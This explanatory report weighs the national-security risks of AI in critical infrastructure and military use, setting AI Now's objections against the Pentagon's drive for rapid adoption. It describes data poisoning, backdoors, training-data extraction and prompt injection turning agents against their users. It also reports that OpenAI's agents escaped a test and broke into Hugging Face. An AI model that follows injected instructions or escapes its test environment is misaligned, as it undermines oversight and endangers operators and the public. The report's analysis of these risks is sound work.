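# National-security risks of AI in critical infrastructure: sensitive data, technical weaknesses and the pressure to deploy quickly

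## Where AI is used in critical infrastructure and how it can fail

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, communications and defence networks whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. Their operators have used machine learning for many years, mostly to forecast demand and spot faults. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have also started using general-purpose AI models that answer questions and write text. A few now let AI adjust physical equipment directly.

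Researchers and officials disagree about whether using AI in critical infrastructure makes a country safer. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argued in a January 2025 New York Times essay that AI endangers national security when governments rush it into these systems. They cited its technical weaknesses and its reliance on sensitive data, meaning personal, operational or classified information whose exposure could help an adversary. Some who disagree think slow adoption is the greater danger. Others, many of them engineers, think operators can use AI safely if they strictly limit its authority.

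### Infrastructure, networks and models

The American legal definition of critical infrastructure goes back to the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, the Act covers systems and assets so vital that losing them "would have a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these. The definition depends on the consequences of loss, regardless of who owns the asset. The statutory text on govinfo includes virtual as well as physical assets, so software can qualify if enough depends on it. The US government recognises sixteen sectors, which vary widely. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a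 range from nationwide banks to water providers with a few thousand customers.

Most of these organisations run two kinds of computer network. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and personnel records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment, such as the device that opens a valve when pressure in a tank gets too high. A fault in IT usually leads to lost data or money, while a fault in OT can wreck a machine or injure someone. Operators therefore tend to keep firewalls between the two, and Crichton and colleagues warn that an AI system spanning both would give an intruder more places to get in.

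A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on very large data sets and adapted to many tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A narrow model does one job, such as predicting tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather and past consumption. Predictive models are typically used on the OT side and language models on the business side, according to *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners. An engineer can list the inputs a demand forecaster will receive and the range each should fall in, but cannot do so for a system that accepts any text. Crichton and colleagues note that such products cannot be thoroughly tested across every possible input.

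What happens to an operator's data depends on how it reaches the model. In training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs better fit a large data set. This spreads traces of the data across the weights, so no one can simply look up an item and delete it. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, specialised set, such as a utility's maintenance logs, so the utility's own information ends up in the weights too. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. The documents stay in a separate store, and when a user asks a question, software searches the store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. An operator can remove a document from the store or restrict who may search it, but whoever hosts the model still receives the passages. That is one reason the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body,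 sees a privacy benefit in models that a utility can run on its own machines. In the same analysis, published by Utility Dive, EPRI found that letting models search the open web raised their scores by only 2 to 4 per cent and introduced a risk of misleading material.

Military networks count as critical infrastructure under the statute because security is the first harm it lists. They also share suppliers and machinery with civilian services. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, describes AI, including systems that carry out tasks without human oversight, spreading quickly through US government, defence and infrastructure systems. The main risk it identifies is that an interruption at the data centres supporting these systems could cause failures in other critical systems. Similarly, if a defence ministry and a water company build on the same foundation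 model, a flaw in that model reaches both.

### From search tool to controller

Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power station, uses AI as a search assistant. Maureen Zawalick, a vice-president at the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), a start-up called Atomic Canyon downloaded about 53 million pages of public documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and built models that can match a question in the industry's jargon to passages with a similar meaning. The first users searched only those public documents. PG&E planned to let the assistant retrieve information from the plant's internal files later in 2025, using processors inside the plant with no cloud connection.

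The tool also writes short summaries, and a wrong one could mislead a technician. But the instructions themselves would not change, and staff could go back to searching the old way. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told the reporters there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". Tamara Kneese, of the non-profit Data & Society, accepted that a narrow search tool can save time but doubted that the plant's use of AI would stop there.

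A model's mistakes matter more when people act on its predictions. Grid operators decide hours ahead which power stations to have ready, and a demand forecast that is too low leaves them short of reserve. Lee and Hernandez-Mejia's *Understanding AI Adoption in the Power Industry* (2026) reports on interviews that their research centre at Georgia Tech held with two American utilities in August 2025. One, an investor-owned company, had used machine learning for forecasting and analytics for decades. Maintenance crews also rely on predictions. Baltimore Gas & Electric has worked with the chip maker Nvidia on drones whose image models flag cracks and decay in poles and insulators, and several larger utilities use similar systems.

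Some products sit between the search assistant and the forecaster. EPRI offers a tool that answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms and helps staff decide which to deal with first (EPRI, 2026). It sends no commands, but an operator who trusts a bad ranking may attend to the wrong alarm.

Several AI agents now directly control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that supplied the system. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial, error and reward. They learned in a simulator of the plant, where Yokogawa evaluated their reliability before introducing them to the real unit in three phases. Yokogawa tied them into the plant's existing control system so that the established safety functions would still apply. It reports early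 savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and around 5 per cent in power. These are the vendor's own figures for the efficiency of a system still under evaluation, and Yokogawa published no error rate. The agents are also narrow models built for one process, so their record would reveal little about how a language model might behave in the same role.

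### How common each use is

Official statistics give only a rough idea of how widely AI is used in critical infrastructure. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8 per cent of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026, with higher rates in the information sector (39.7 per cent) and in finance and insurance (33.9 per cent). Data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that 20 per cent of EU companies used AI in 2025, with rates of more than 60 per cent in information and communication, 34 per cent in electricity and other utilities, and generally below 12 per cent in transport. Both sources count AI use in any business activity, so they don't distinguish a power company that drafts press releases with a chatbot from one that uses AI in its control room.

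Crichton and colleagues at CSET found the same lack of clarity in federal agencies' reports on AI in finance, energy and water. The reports often didn't specify whether a system was generative or an older predictive type, or whether it had been installed or only proposed. They did show that prediction and anomaly detection were mature uses, some dating back to the 1990s, but they contained no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). Since that 2024 review, tools such as EPRI's alarm assistant have begun to bring generative AI into OT. Adoption also depends on money. Small utilities often run old or custom-built equipment that produces little usable data, and they struggle to hire people who understand AI.

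Surveys of people who work with operational technology (OT) give more direct evidence, though their respondents may not be typical. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a cyber-security training organisation, in which 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. If the same share applies to organisations, at most about a tenth have AI that can act on equipment. That estimate leaves out another 26 per cent of deployments, where respondents were unsure whether the AI could do this. An AI supplier, a cloud host and an automation vendor may each provide part of such a system, and SANS found that no single party documents whether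 the complete system can send commands.

Two vendors' surveys are consistent with this. Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders and found that 19 per cent used AI across four or more operational areas, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). Trend's *Honeywell* covers Honeywell's 2026 benchmark, in which 72 per cent reported AI-enabled threat detection in OT security but only 23 per cent had it operating autonomously. Assistants and predictive models are therefore common and AI that issues commands is rare, although some operators cannot tell whether they have it.

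### The weaknesses in dispute

Much of the debate over adoption concerns failures inside the model. In data poisoning, an adversary plants material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves. The most worrying result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. Foundation models are more exposed than narrow models because developers gather much of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. To poison a narrow model trained on a plant's own sensor readings, an attacker would generally have to reach the sensors, the stored records or someone who handles them.

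Sensitive data can also leak. Models sometimes store specific passages from their training data, which researchers call memorization. Recovering those passages from a model's outputs is called training-data extraction. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that even short-lived measurements of voltage or pressure may persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them. Participants in the CSET workshop also described simpler leaks, in which an AI supplier stores an operator's data on its own servers or an employee pastes confidential information into an outside chatbot. Some pointed out that an operator may have to map its networks to judge whether an AI product would be useful, and that the map would then be a target for theft.

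AI systems can also be brittle, meaning that they perform well in tests but tend to fail on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A demand-forecasting model trained on mild winters may do badly in a record freeze, when the grid has the least spare capacity. Brittleness fits poorly with how regulated industries work. Crichton and colleagues observe that infrastructure providers are used to rules that a system either meets or does not, whereas a model produces a given output only with some probability. Assurance is engineers' term for evidence, gathered before a system is used, that it meets a stated limit on failure. Whether anyone can provide this evidence for a foundation model is one of the harder questions in the dispute.

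### With an attacker and without

The events often grouped together as "AI threats" to infrastructure have different causes and remedies. In a voluntary framework of November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security distinguished attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures of design and implementation, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). Crichton and colleagues use only two categories, malicious use and the vulnerabilities or failures of installed systems, so a sabotaged model and a badly designed one fall into the same category.

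Attackers can use AI against a water company that has never bought an AI product. In the SANS survey that Help Net Security covered, 58 per cent of respondents had seen adaptive malware designed to evade OT detection, 39 per cent had seen automated scanning and exploitation of internet-exposed devices, and one in five had seen deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site staff, such as a cloned voice on the telephone. These figures are uncertain because respondents may misjudge how much AI contributed to an attack. Because these attacks do not depend on the victim using AI, the figures are not evidence that installing it is unsafe, and advocates of rapid adoption can fairly cite them as a reason to want better automated defences.

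Some attacks are possible only where an AI system has been installed. These include poisoning, training-data extraction and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it processes as if they came from its user. An attacker can also bypass the model and take over the connection between it and the plant. According to the SANS report, the controller could then receive a dangerous setpoint (the temperature, pressure or other level it tries to maintain), and the machinery might not withstand it.

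The same bad setpoint could come from a faulty sensor, a coding error or a model that has grown less accurate as the plant around it changed. Better intrusion detection would not prevent any of these. Much then depends on whether staff can run the plant by hand. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports another SANS survey, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said they could do this for more than 48 hours.

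## The case against relying on commercial models

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worked as a safety engineer on nuclear, defence and aviation systems before she joined OpenAI as a contractor. She told the American television programme Amanpour and Company that her field deals with systems whose failure can kill people. Engineers in that field have to provide assurance before anyone relies on a system, and she and Sarah Myers West think nobody can yet provide it for the commercial models that governments are buying.

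Khlaaf and Myers West put this view to a general audience in a New York Times essay on 27 January 2025. In its closing lines, reproduced on the AI Now Institute's website, they warned that "we'll deeply regret it" if leaders pressed ahead in the name of an arms race. They had set out their reasoning three months earlier in *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the military use of foundation models written with Meredith Whittaker of Signal, the encrypted messaging service (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024).

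### The argument in steps

The strongest version of the case combines the essay's warning about infrastructure with the paper's more detailed reasoning:

1. Developers train commercial foundation models on huge collections of text and images. These include personal information that the developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. This is an empirical claim, and few people dispute it.
2. An adversary can recover some of that information by querying the model, or can use the model to watch people and choose targets. This is also empirical. The authors cite experiments for the recovery of data, but mostly precedents and sales pitches for the targeting.
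3. Nobody can trace all the data and human labour behind such a model, so nobody can rule out sabotage during its development. This is an empirical claim about how companies build models today.
4. A government that builds on the model therefore gives attackers new routes into its defence systems and the infrastructure they connect to. This is empirical too, though the size of the risk depends on what the operator connects the model to.
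5. No available defence closes these routes reliably. This is an empirical claim about the state of research in October 2024.
6. The remaining risk outweighs the benefits, so governments should keep military systems and personal data apart from commercial models. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and no experiment could settle it alone.

A foreign intelligence service could use a commercial model against a country's citizens even if their own government had never bought one. Keeping the model out of a power station would not prevent this, although it would remove the attack routes that installing the model creates. The argument therefore supports two independent policies, restricting personal data and restricting deployment.

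### From advertising data to target lists

Khlaaf and her co-authors criticized the policy debate for focusing on whether AI might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They regarded that danger as hypothetical, whereas armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), which means identifying and locating people and things and passing that information to the people who decide on strikes.

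Personal data collected for marketing can also help an enemy find a person. *Tracking The Trackers* (2026), a study of commercial surveillance on US Army networks, describes how advertising technology on websites collects locations, phone numbers and home addresses, which data brokers then combine into individual profiles. Even harmless-looking metadata, such as records of who called whom and when, can be enough. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, once said that "we kill people based on metadata". Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes this as an apparent reference to drone strikes under President Obama.

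Foundation models can speed up surveillance. An analyst once had to search number-plate records, face-recognition databases and social media separately and combine the results by hand. In *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?* (Communications of the ACM, 2026), Kugler quotes Khlaaf's warning that a government can merge such data sets into one model and query it about whole populations. Khlaaf added that the resulting correlations can falsely implicate people. *Mind the Gap* gives a small civilian example, in which someone combined smart glasses, a face-recognition service and a language model to work out strangers' names and jobs.

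The paper's military precedents are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal information to support targeting decisions in Gaza. The authors link these systems to a large civilian death toll but acknowledge that none is a foundation model. The cases therefore show that an army will choose targets using error-prone predictions about people, but not that commercial models make this easier. The authors based that claim largely on what companies were offering in 2024. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources, and Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to the Pentagon as a battlefield tool.

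By August 2026 Khlaaf could cite actual military use. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview about an AI Now report of the same name, she said the US military had confirmed it was using Anthropic's Claude in targeting, through Palantir's Maven system. She also described an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli army's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case the software confused a word for "payment" with "payload" and people were put on a target list, although someone caught the mistake.

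These examples make the danger of using language models in targeting much more concrete, but they give less support to the claim about training data. The Israeli army supplied the intercepted messages itself, and the model would have mistranslated them whether or not its developer had trained it on anyone's personal records. Similarly, an adversary who wants a soldier's home address may find it easier to buy it from a data broker than to extract it from a chatbot. A model could then analyse the purchased records. Removing personal records from training data would not prevent this, and a ban on selling them would address it more directly.

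The United States has taken steps towards such a ban. An executive order of February 2024 aimed to keep Americans' bulk personal data from "countries of concern", and in 2025 the Justice Department issued rules prohibiting its sale to them, as *Tracking The Trackers* notes. Khlaaf and her co-authors welcomed the order's premise that personal data is a security matter, but objected that its restrictions covered the data and not the models trained on it. A company barred from selling a set of records could then still sell access to a model that reveals them. How serious this gap is depends on how much of the data an outsider can recover from the model.

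### Why limits on computing power or weights miss the problem

When the paper appeared, American policymakers judged a model's danger largely by the computing power used to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The theory was that more computation produces more capable models, and that sufficiently capable ones might help people make weapons of mass destruction.

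Khlaaf and her co-authors objected that almost no existing model reached the threshold and that developers had matched large models using much less computation. A small model built for a single task could also serve an army well. More fundamentally, a count of operations does not measure what a model has learned. If one developer trained a model on chemistry textbooks and another used the same amount of computation to train one on people's location records, both would report the same number.

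The complaint that the threshold caught almost nothing is out of date, since developers have trained far larger models and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The point about content still holds. The authors observe that the chips and algorithms behind AI are not especially distinctive. Researchers developed the basic neural networks between the 1960s and the 1980s, and export controls already cover many of the components. Models differ mostly in their data. American export law already restricts some military information, so the authors suggest extending such restrictions to data that supports AI for surveillance and targeting.

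They were equally doubtful that keeping a model's weights secret would protect the personal information encoded in them. An outsider with ordinary access to the model doesn't need the weights to test whether a particular record was in its training data, extract memorized passages, or train a copy on its answers.

The paper goes further and calls the whole discussion of publishing weights futile, which is too strong. One study it cites recovered only part of a commercial language model. Anyone with the complete weights can run the model privately and retrain it to drop its safeguards, which a customer using it through a website cannot do. Keeping weights secret therefore offers some protection against misuse, even if it does little for the people whose data went into the model.

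### What nobody can trace

Traceability means a documented record of where a system's data, components and changes came from. If an aircraft part fails, investigators can use such records to find who made it and which other aircraft have parts from the same batch. No comparable record exists for a commercial foundation model. Its developer may have collected text from millions of websites whose authors are unknown and hired contractors to label some of it. Other workers then score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher scores (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

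Each of these people has some influence over how the model behaves. According to the paper, debates about human control of weapons usually focus on the officer who approves a strike and overlook the workers who shaped the system months or years before. A hostile worker could score answers to weaken the model on a chosen subject, and a careless one could do similar damage by accident. Outsiders could also attempt data poisoning. The paper cites some support for this concern inside the armed forces. Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, had said that commercial models have inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operational use.

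This part of the case applies to civilian infrastructure better than the part about targeting. A water company has no target list, but a language model it installs has the same unknown history and may also be able to read the company's network maps. How far an attacker could get depends on whether the model only searches documents or can write to a controller, and *Mind the Gap* does not distinguish between the two.

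Armed forces may also lack records of when they used AI. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, and The Independent looked into a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior American official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson later told the investigators there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had assisted in this one. Logging when AI is used is simpler than recording everything that went into a model, and the Pentagon could do it regardless of who built the software. The lack of such a log suggests that buying military-only models would not by itself produce the documentation that safety engineers expect.

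### What the authors want instead

Khlaaf and her co-authors ask policymakers to treat personal information in training data as a national-security risk, and to restrict its flow both to adversaries and into models. They would require traceability in any military AI system. They also want limits on what intelligence agencies may buy, because a government that trains a model on data from brokers can obtain information that it would otherwise need a warrant to get.

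The established safety engineering they demand follows what they call a claim-oriented approach, in which a developer states a narrow claim that tests could disprove, then gathers evidence for it. For example, a developer could claim that an alarm-ranking tool will put a given type of fault among its top three alarms in all but one of 10,000 cases. "This model is safe" would be too broad. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for its four contracts with frontier AI companies. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting held by Columbia University, repeated the charge that organisations using foundation models for ISTAR had yet to demonstrate rigorous development. The proceedings cite *Mind the Gap*, so they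 are better evidence that the argument has spread than that it is correct.

The proposal for a separate military pipeline is more tentative. The paper proposes that governments assess whether they could develop military-only models without building on commercial ones, and whether these would be more accurate and protect intelligence better. It acknowledges that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak data through their answers, so it is unclear how much a separate pipeline would help.

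### AI Now's position in 2026

Governments have mostly chosen to use commercial models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. AI Now has meanwhile stated its objections more strongly. In 2024 Khlaaf and her co-authors wrote that it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems from commercial models. Khlaaf (2025), responding to the British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, wrote that the purported benefits of using frontier AI in defence could not justify the trade-off.

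The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents*, published on 8 July 2026, went further. Khlaaf and her colleague Boyan Milanov tested AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on a job their makers advertise, checking third-party software for security flaws. They found that prompt injection could turn an agent against its user despite the products' existing safeguards. The institute concluded that agentic AI, meaning models that take actions on a computer, is "not fit for purpose" in safety-critical and national-security work. It advised organisations not to use such agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

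The detailed advice is narrower than that headline. It warns against letting an agent take in untrusted data if the agent can also run code of its choosing or reach security-critical systems, or if its output goes unchecked into an automated process or informs a safety-critical decision. An operator would so have to ask who can write the material its AI reads. EPRI's alarm assistant could meet this advice if it read only the plant's own records, but not if it also drew on web pages or suppliers' emails.

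AI Now does not consider human approval a sufficient remedy. People tend to approve a machine's repeated requests without checking them, especially under time pressure, which researchers call automation bias. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that this bias makes the distinction between a weapon that selects its own targets and software that recommends them to an officer superficial in practice. She holds the system's designers and the people who deploy it responsible for the result, and objects to describing AI as "going rogue" because that shifts the blame to a machine.

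Khlaaf also wants someone other than the AI companies to judge the risks. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported in September 2026 that Pentagon contracts called for the companies to forecast dangers their own products might pose. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and asked for independent assessment. Later that month she made a similar case in *Nature*, comparing AI companies with airlines and banks, which face outside oversight and real penalties. She was still pressing the issue of military reliability on the BBC on 1 December, according to the AI Now Institute's list of its press coverage.

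The evidence gives less support to her scepticism about what the models can do. In April 2026 she complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates for its Mythos model and had not compared it with existing security tools, and in June she called its announcement "a marketing post", according to an earlier list from the AI Now Institute. But in tests that April, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated network intrusion from start to finish without human help. That doesn't settle whether such models are reliable enough for defenders, because an attacker can use a model that fails most of the time, while a control room may not be able to tolerate even one failure.

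### From "vulnerable" to "unfit for use"

Vulnerability to attack doesn't by itself make a foundation model unfit for use. Its fitness also depends on the job, the effects of a successful attack, and the alternatives. Armies similarly depend on radio and satellite navigation, even though an enemy can jam both, because the equipment is useful and units can train to work without it.

Khlaaf and her co-authors apply a rule from safety engineering that the builder of a critical system must prove it is safe enough, rather than critics having to prove it is dangerous. They write that it may be impossible to secure commercial models to the level that military use requires. If so, the rule excludes those models. This argument is persuasive where a failure could kill people and staff would have no time to intervene. It is much less persuasive for a tool like Diablo Canyon's document search, which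 staff could do without.

Part of the argument that commercial models are unfit concerns failures that happen without an attack. A US Air Force target-recognition system proved brittle in a 2021 test, and *Mind the Gap* cites simulated conflicts in which off-the-shelf models often escalated. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the systems' baseline accuracy and reliability was 30 to 60 per cent, which she likened to indiscriminate targeting. That range can't apply to every model and task. Judging any one system fairly would require comparing its error rate on a specific task with that of people doing the same task without it. Both *Mind the Gap* and Khlaaf's 2025 statement describe the benefits as insufficient, but neither measures those benefits or what would be lost without them.

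The claim that no effective defence exists also needs qualifying. The 2024 paper said that no approach could "reliably prevent personal data exposure in current foundation models". That leaves room for a defence that stops most attacks, which might be enough for some uses. The paper's evidence was also narrower than its conclusion. To show that attackers can recover data even after a developer tries to make a model "unlearn" it, the paper cited a study whose title specifies simple models. A study it cited repeatedly on training-data extraction concerned image generators. Both studies are good reasons to worry about large language models, but neither tests every defence for them, let alone defences developed later.

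AI Now's July 2026 experiment updates part of the claim by showing that prompt injection could still defeat the safeguards in two leading companies' agents. As a proof of concept, it cannot show how often this would happen in service. The institute attributes the problem to the models' design, which does not let them reliably distinguish instructions from data. If that is right, the remaining defences are mostly outside the model, in the limits the operator sets on what it can read and do.

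Khlaaf herself accepts that such defences have some value. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, she said in September 2026 that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well before they reached its data, according to the AI Now Institute. Engineers who favour limited use of AI could say much the same. AI Now's answer is that restricting an agent's freedom reduces the danger without removing it, and every restriction also makes the agent less useful. A tool that searches manuals loses little when its owner cuts it off from everything else, but an agent meant to defend a network by reading hostile material and acting on what it finds could lose most of its purpose.

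## The case for rapid adoption

Eleven days after the New York Times essay appeared, Fox News published *AI can't wait*, a reply by Horacio Rozanski (2025), who thought the essay had the danger backwards and called speed "our most important weapon". Rozanski is chairman, chief executive and president of Booz Allen, a consulting and technology contractor that works mainly for the US government, so faster adoption would bring his company business. He disclosed the connection, describing Booz Allen as a company "supporting critical national security missions".

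Rozanski's reasoning is mostly about China. He wrote that Chinese companies have state-backed venture capital, build on stolen American research, pass their best technology straight to the People's Liberation Army and face far fewer rules. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had just announced models it said were cheaper and faster than American ones. Rozanski admitted that nobody had verified this, but concluded that the United States must not slow down. He wanted it to do in two years what would take a decade under current processes.

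Rozanski did not respond to the essay's technical claims, including those about poisoned training data and secrets leaking from models. He endorsed "responsible use" without explaining which checks it would require. His examples, such as target recognition and countering drones, are military, but the essay also warned about civilian infrastructure.

### The Pentagon's strategy

Within a year, Rozanski's view was official policy. The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from its head, Pete Hegseth, dated 9 January 2026. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force that uses AI in everything from office work to combat, and he ordered staff to redesign old ways of working around AI. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" were to lead this change. One gives staff access to chatbots. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents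 for managing battles, including "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.

The memorandum is full of deadlines. The most important are:

- An office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must justify the refusal within seven days.
- Each military department, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would follow the first seven.
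- Users had to demonstrate early versions of the seven projects within six months.
- Contracts for AI services had to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.
- Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, which becomes a main criterion for choosing them.

Hegseth requires officials to eliminate "blockers" that hold up experiments and fielding. His list includes "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and the authorization a system needs before it can run on a military network. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In remarks published by Air University, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

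This doesn't abolish testing. Slow approval has drawbacks, and a rule written for older software may serve no purpose for a chatbot. But Hegseth ordered measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, and did not ask for error rates. The 30-day target is also hard to reconcile with assurance. Evidence about one model does not automatically apply to its successor, so a team that needs three months to test a model would always be working on an old one.

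The strategy's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means that an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and users intend. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. The memorandum applies the same rule to software that drafts travel orders and software that chooses targets, though his claim may well be right for the first and wrong for the second.

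*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, calls the Pentagon's urgency appropriate but questions this trade-off. It argues that trust will increasingly limit what the military can do with AI. An agent that plans operations is more useful when it can connect to command systems, but commanders would be reckless to connect it without good evidence of how it will behave. On that view, alignment research is part of rapid adoption.

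### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the chatbot project, has reached the most people so far. The website gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The department launched it with Google's Gemini a month before the strategy, on 9 December 2025, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Staff found out through a pop-up on their work computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office had wondered whether an adversary had hacked them.

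ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The portal does not offer Anthropic's Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October. The plan followed a dispute that CNAS attributes partly to different views of reliability and alignment.

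Usage grew quickly. In June, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the number of AI users had risen from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. He said the old rules on what staff could use AI for had been unclear, "so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

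Those totals may exaggerate how much people rely on it. Michael spoke of 1.5 million people using AI every day, but CDAO counted 1.6 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts over the first six months, or at most two or three prompts per person per week. Many users joined late, so the average for established users would be higher. The department's announcements include no error rates. At launch, the department said that connecting Gemini to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable", but web search improved results only slightly in EPRI's tests.

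Staff may enter controlled unclassified information into GenAI.mil, meaning sensitive but unclassified government information that needs specific safeguards (Military Times, 2026). The platform meets Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's cloud-security standard for some of this material. Cameron Stanley, who runs CDAO, said at the end of June that he planned to take the platform to higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). OpenAI promises that the data will stay inside the government's environment and will not be used to train its public or commercial models. That removes one way secrets could leak, but training a dedicated model on classified records would create another.

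An assistant that can read many files may also produce something more sensitive than any one of them. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Someone gives an AI system maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected, and asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer lists weak points that no single document contained. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody writes that people grow careless when using a tool feels like conversation, and that training cannot fully prevent this across millions of exchanges.

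Neither objection shows that GenAI.mil was a mistake. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A clerk can usually correct a bad summary before it does harm. Rapid adoption is easiest to defend for this kind of work, provided the department controls which files the assistant can combine.

### Military advantage

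The most common argument for speed is that rivals will otherwise gain a military advantage. Joseph Dunford, Frances Townsend and Michael Morell, three former senior national-security officials, make this argument in The Daily Signal's *AI Isn't the Future of Our National Security. It's the Present*. They believe countries that move quickly will "lock in advantages that compound over time". If they are right, a country that waits two years could fall behind permanently.

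Supporters of rapid adoption have impressive examples. Two American companies used AI-driven design and manufacturing to take a cruise missile from concept to flight-tested hardware in 16 weeks. The V-BAT drone, built by Shield AI, flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in a year and coped with Russian jamming that had grounded many other American drones.

However, the missile's makers used AI to shorten the design work and still tested the missile in flight before anyone relied on it. The drone does a limited job, and its operators can observe the results. Both cases support using AI quickly where people can test what it produces, but we can learn little from them about putting a general-purpose language model in charge of decisions.

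A permanent lead is also doubtful. Hegseth's memorandum suggests one way it could happen, since two decades of American combat data could help train systems that no other army can copy. But models and methods spread quickly. Rozanski's own example, DeepSeek, had apparently closed much of the gap at lower cost, which suggests that a country can recover from a slow start.

Fielding a system quickly also gives an army no advantage if the system fails. CNAS reports that a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let an Iraqi missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied crew members. Engineers could trace the rules in that software line by line, which they can't do with a neural network.

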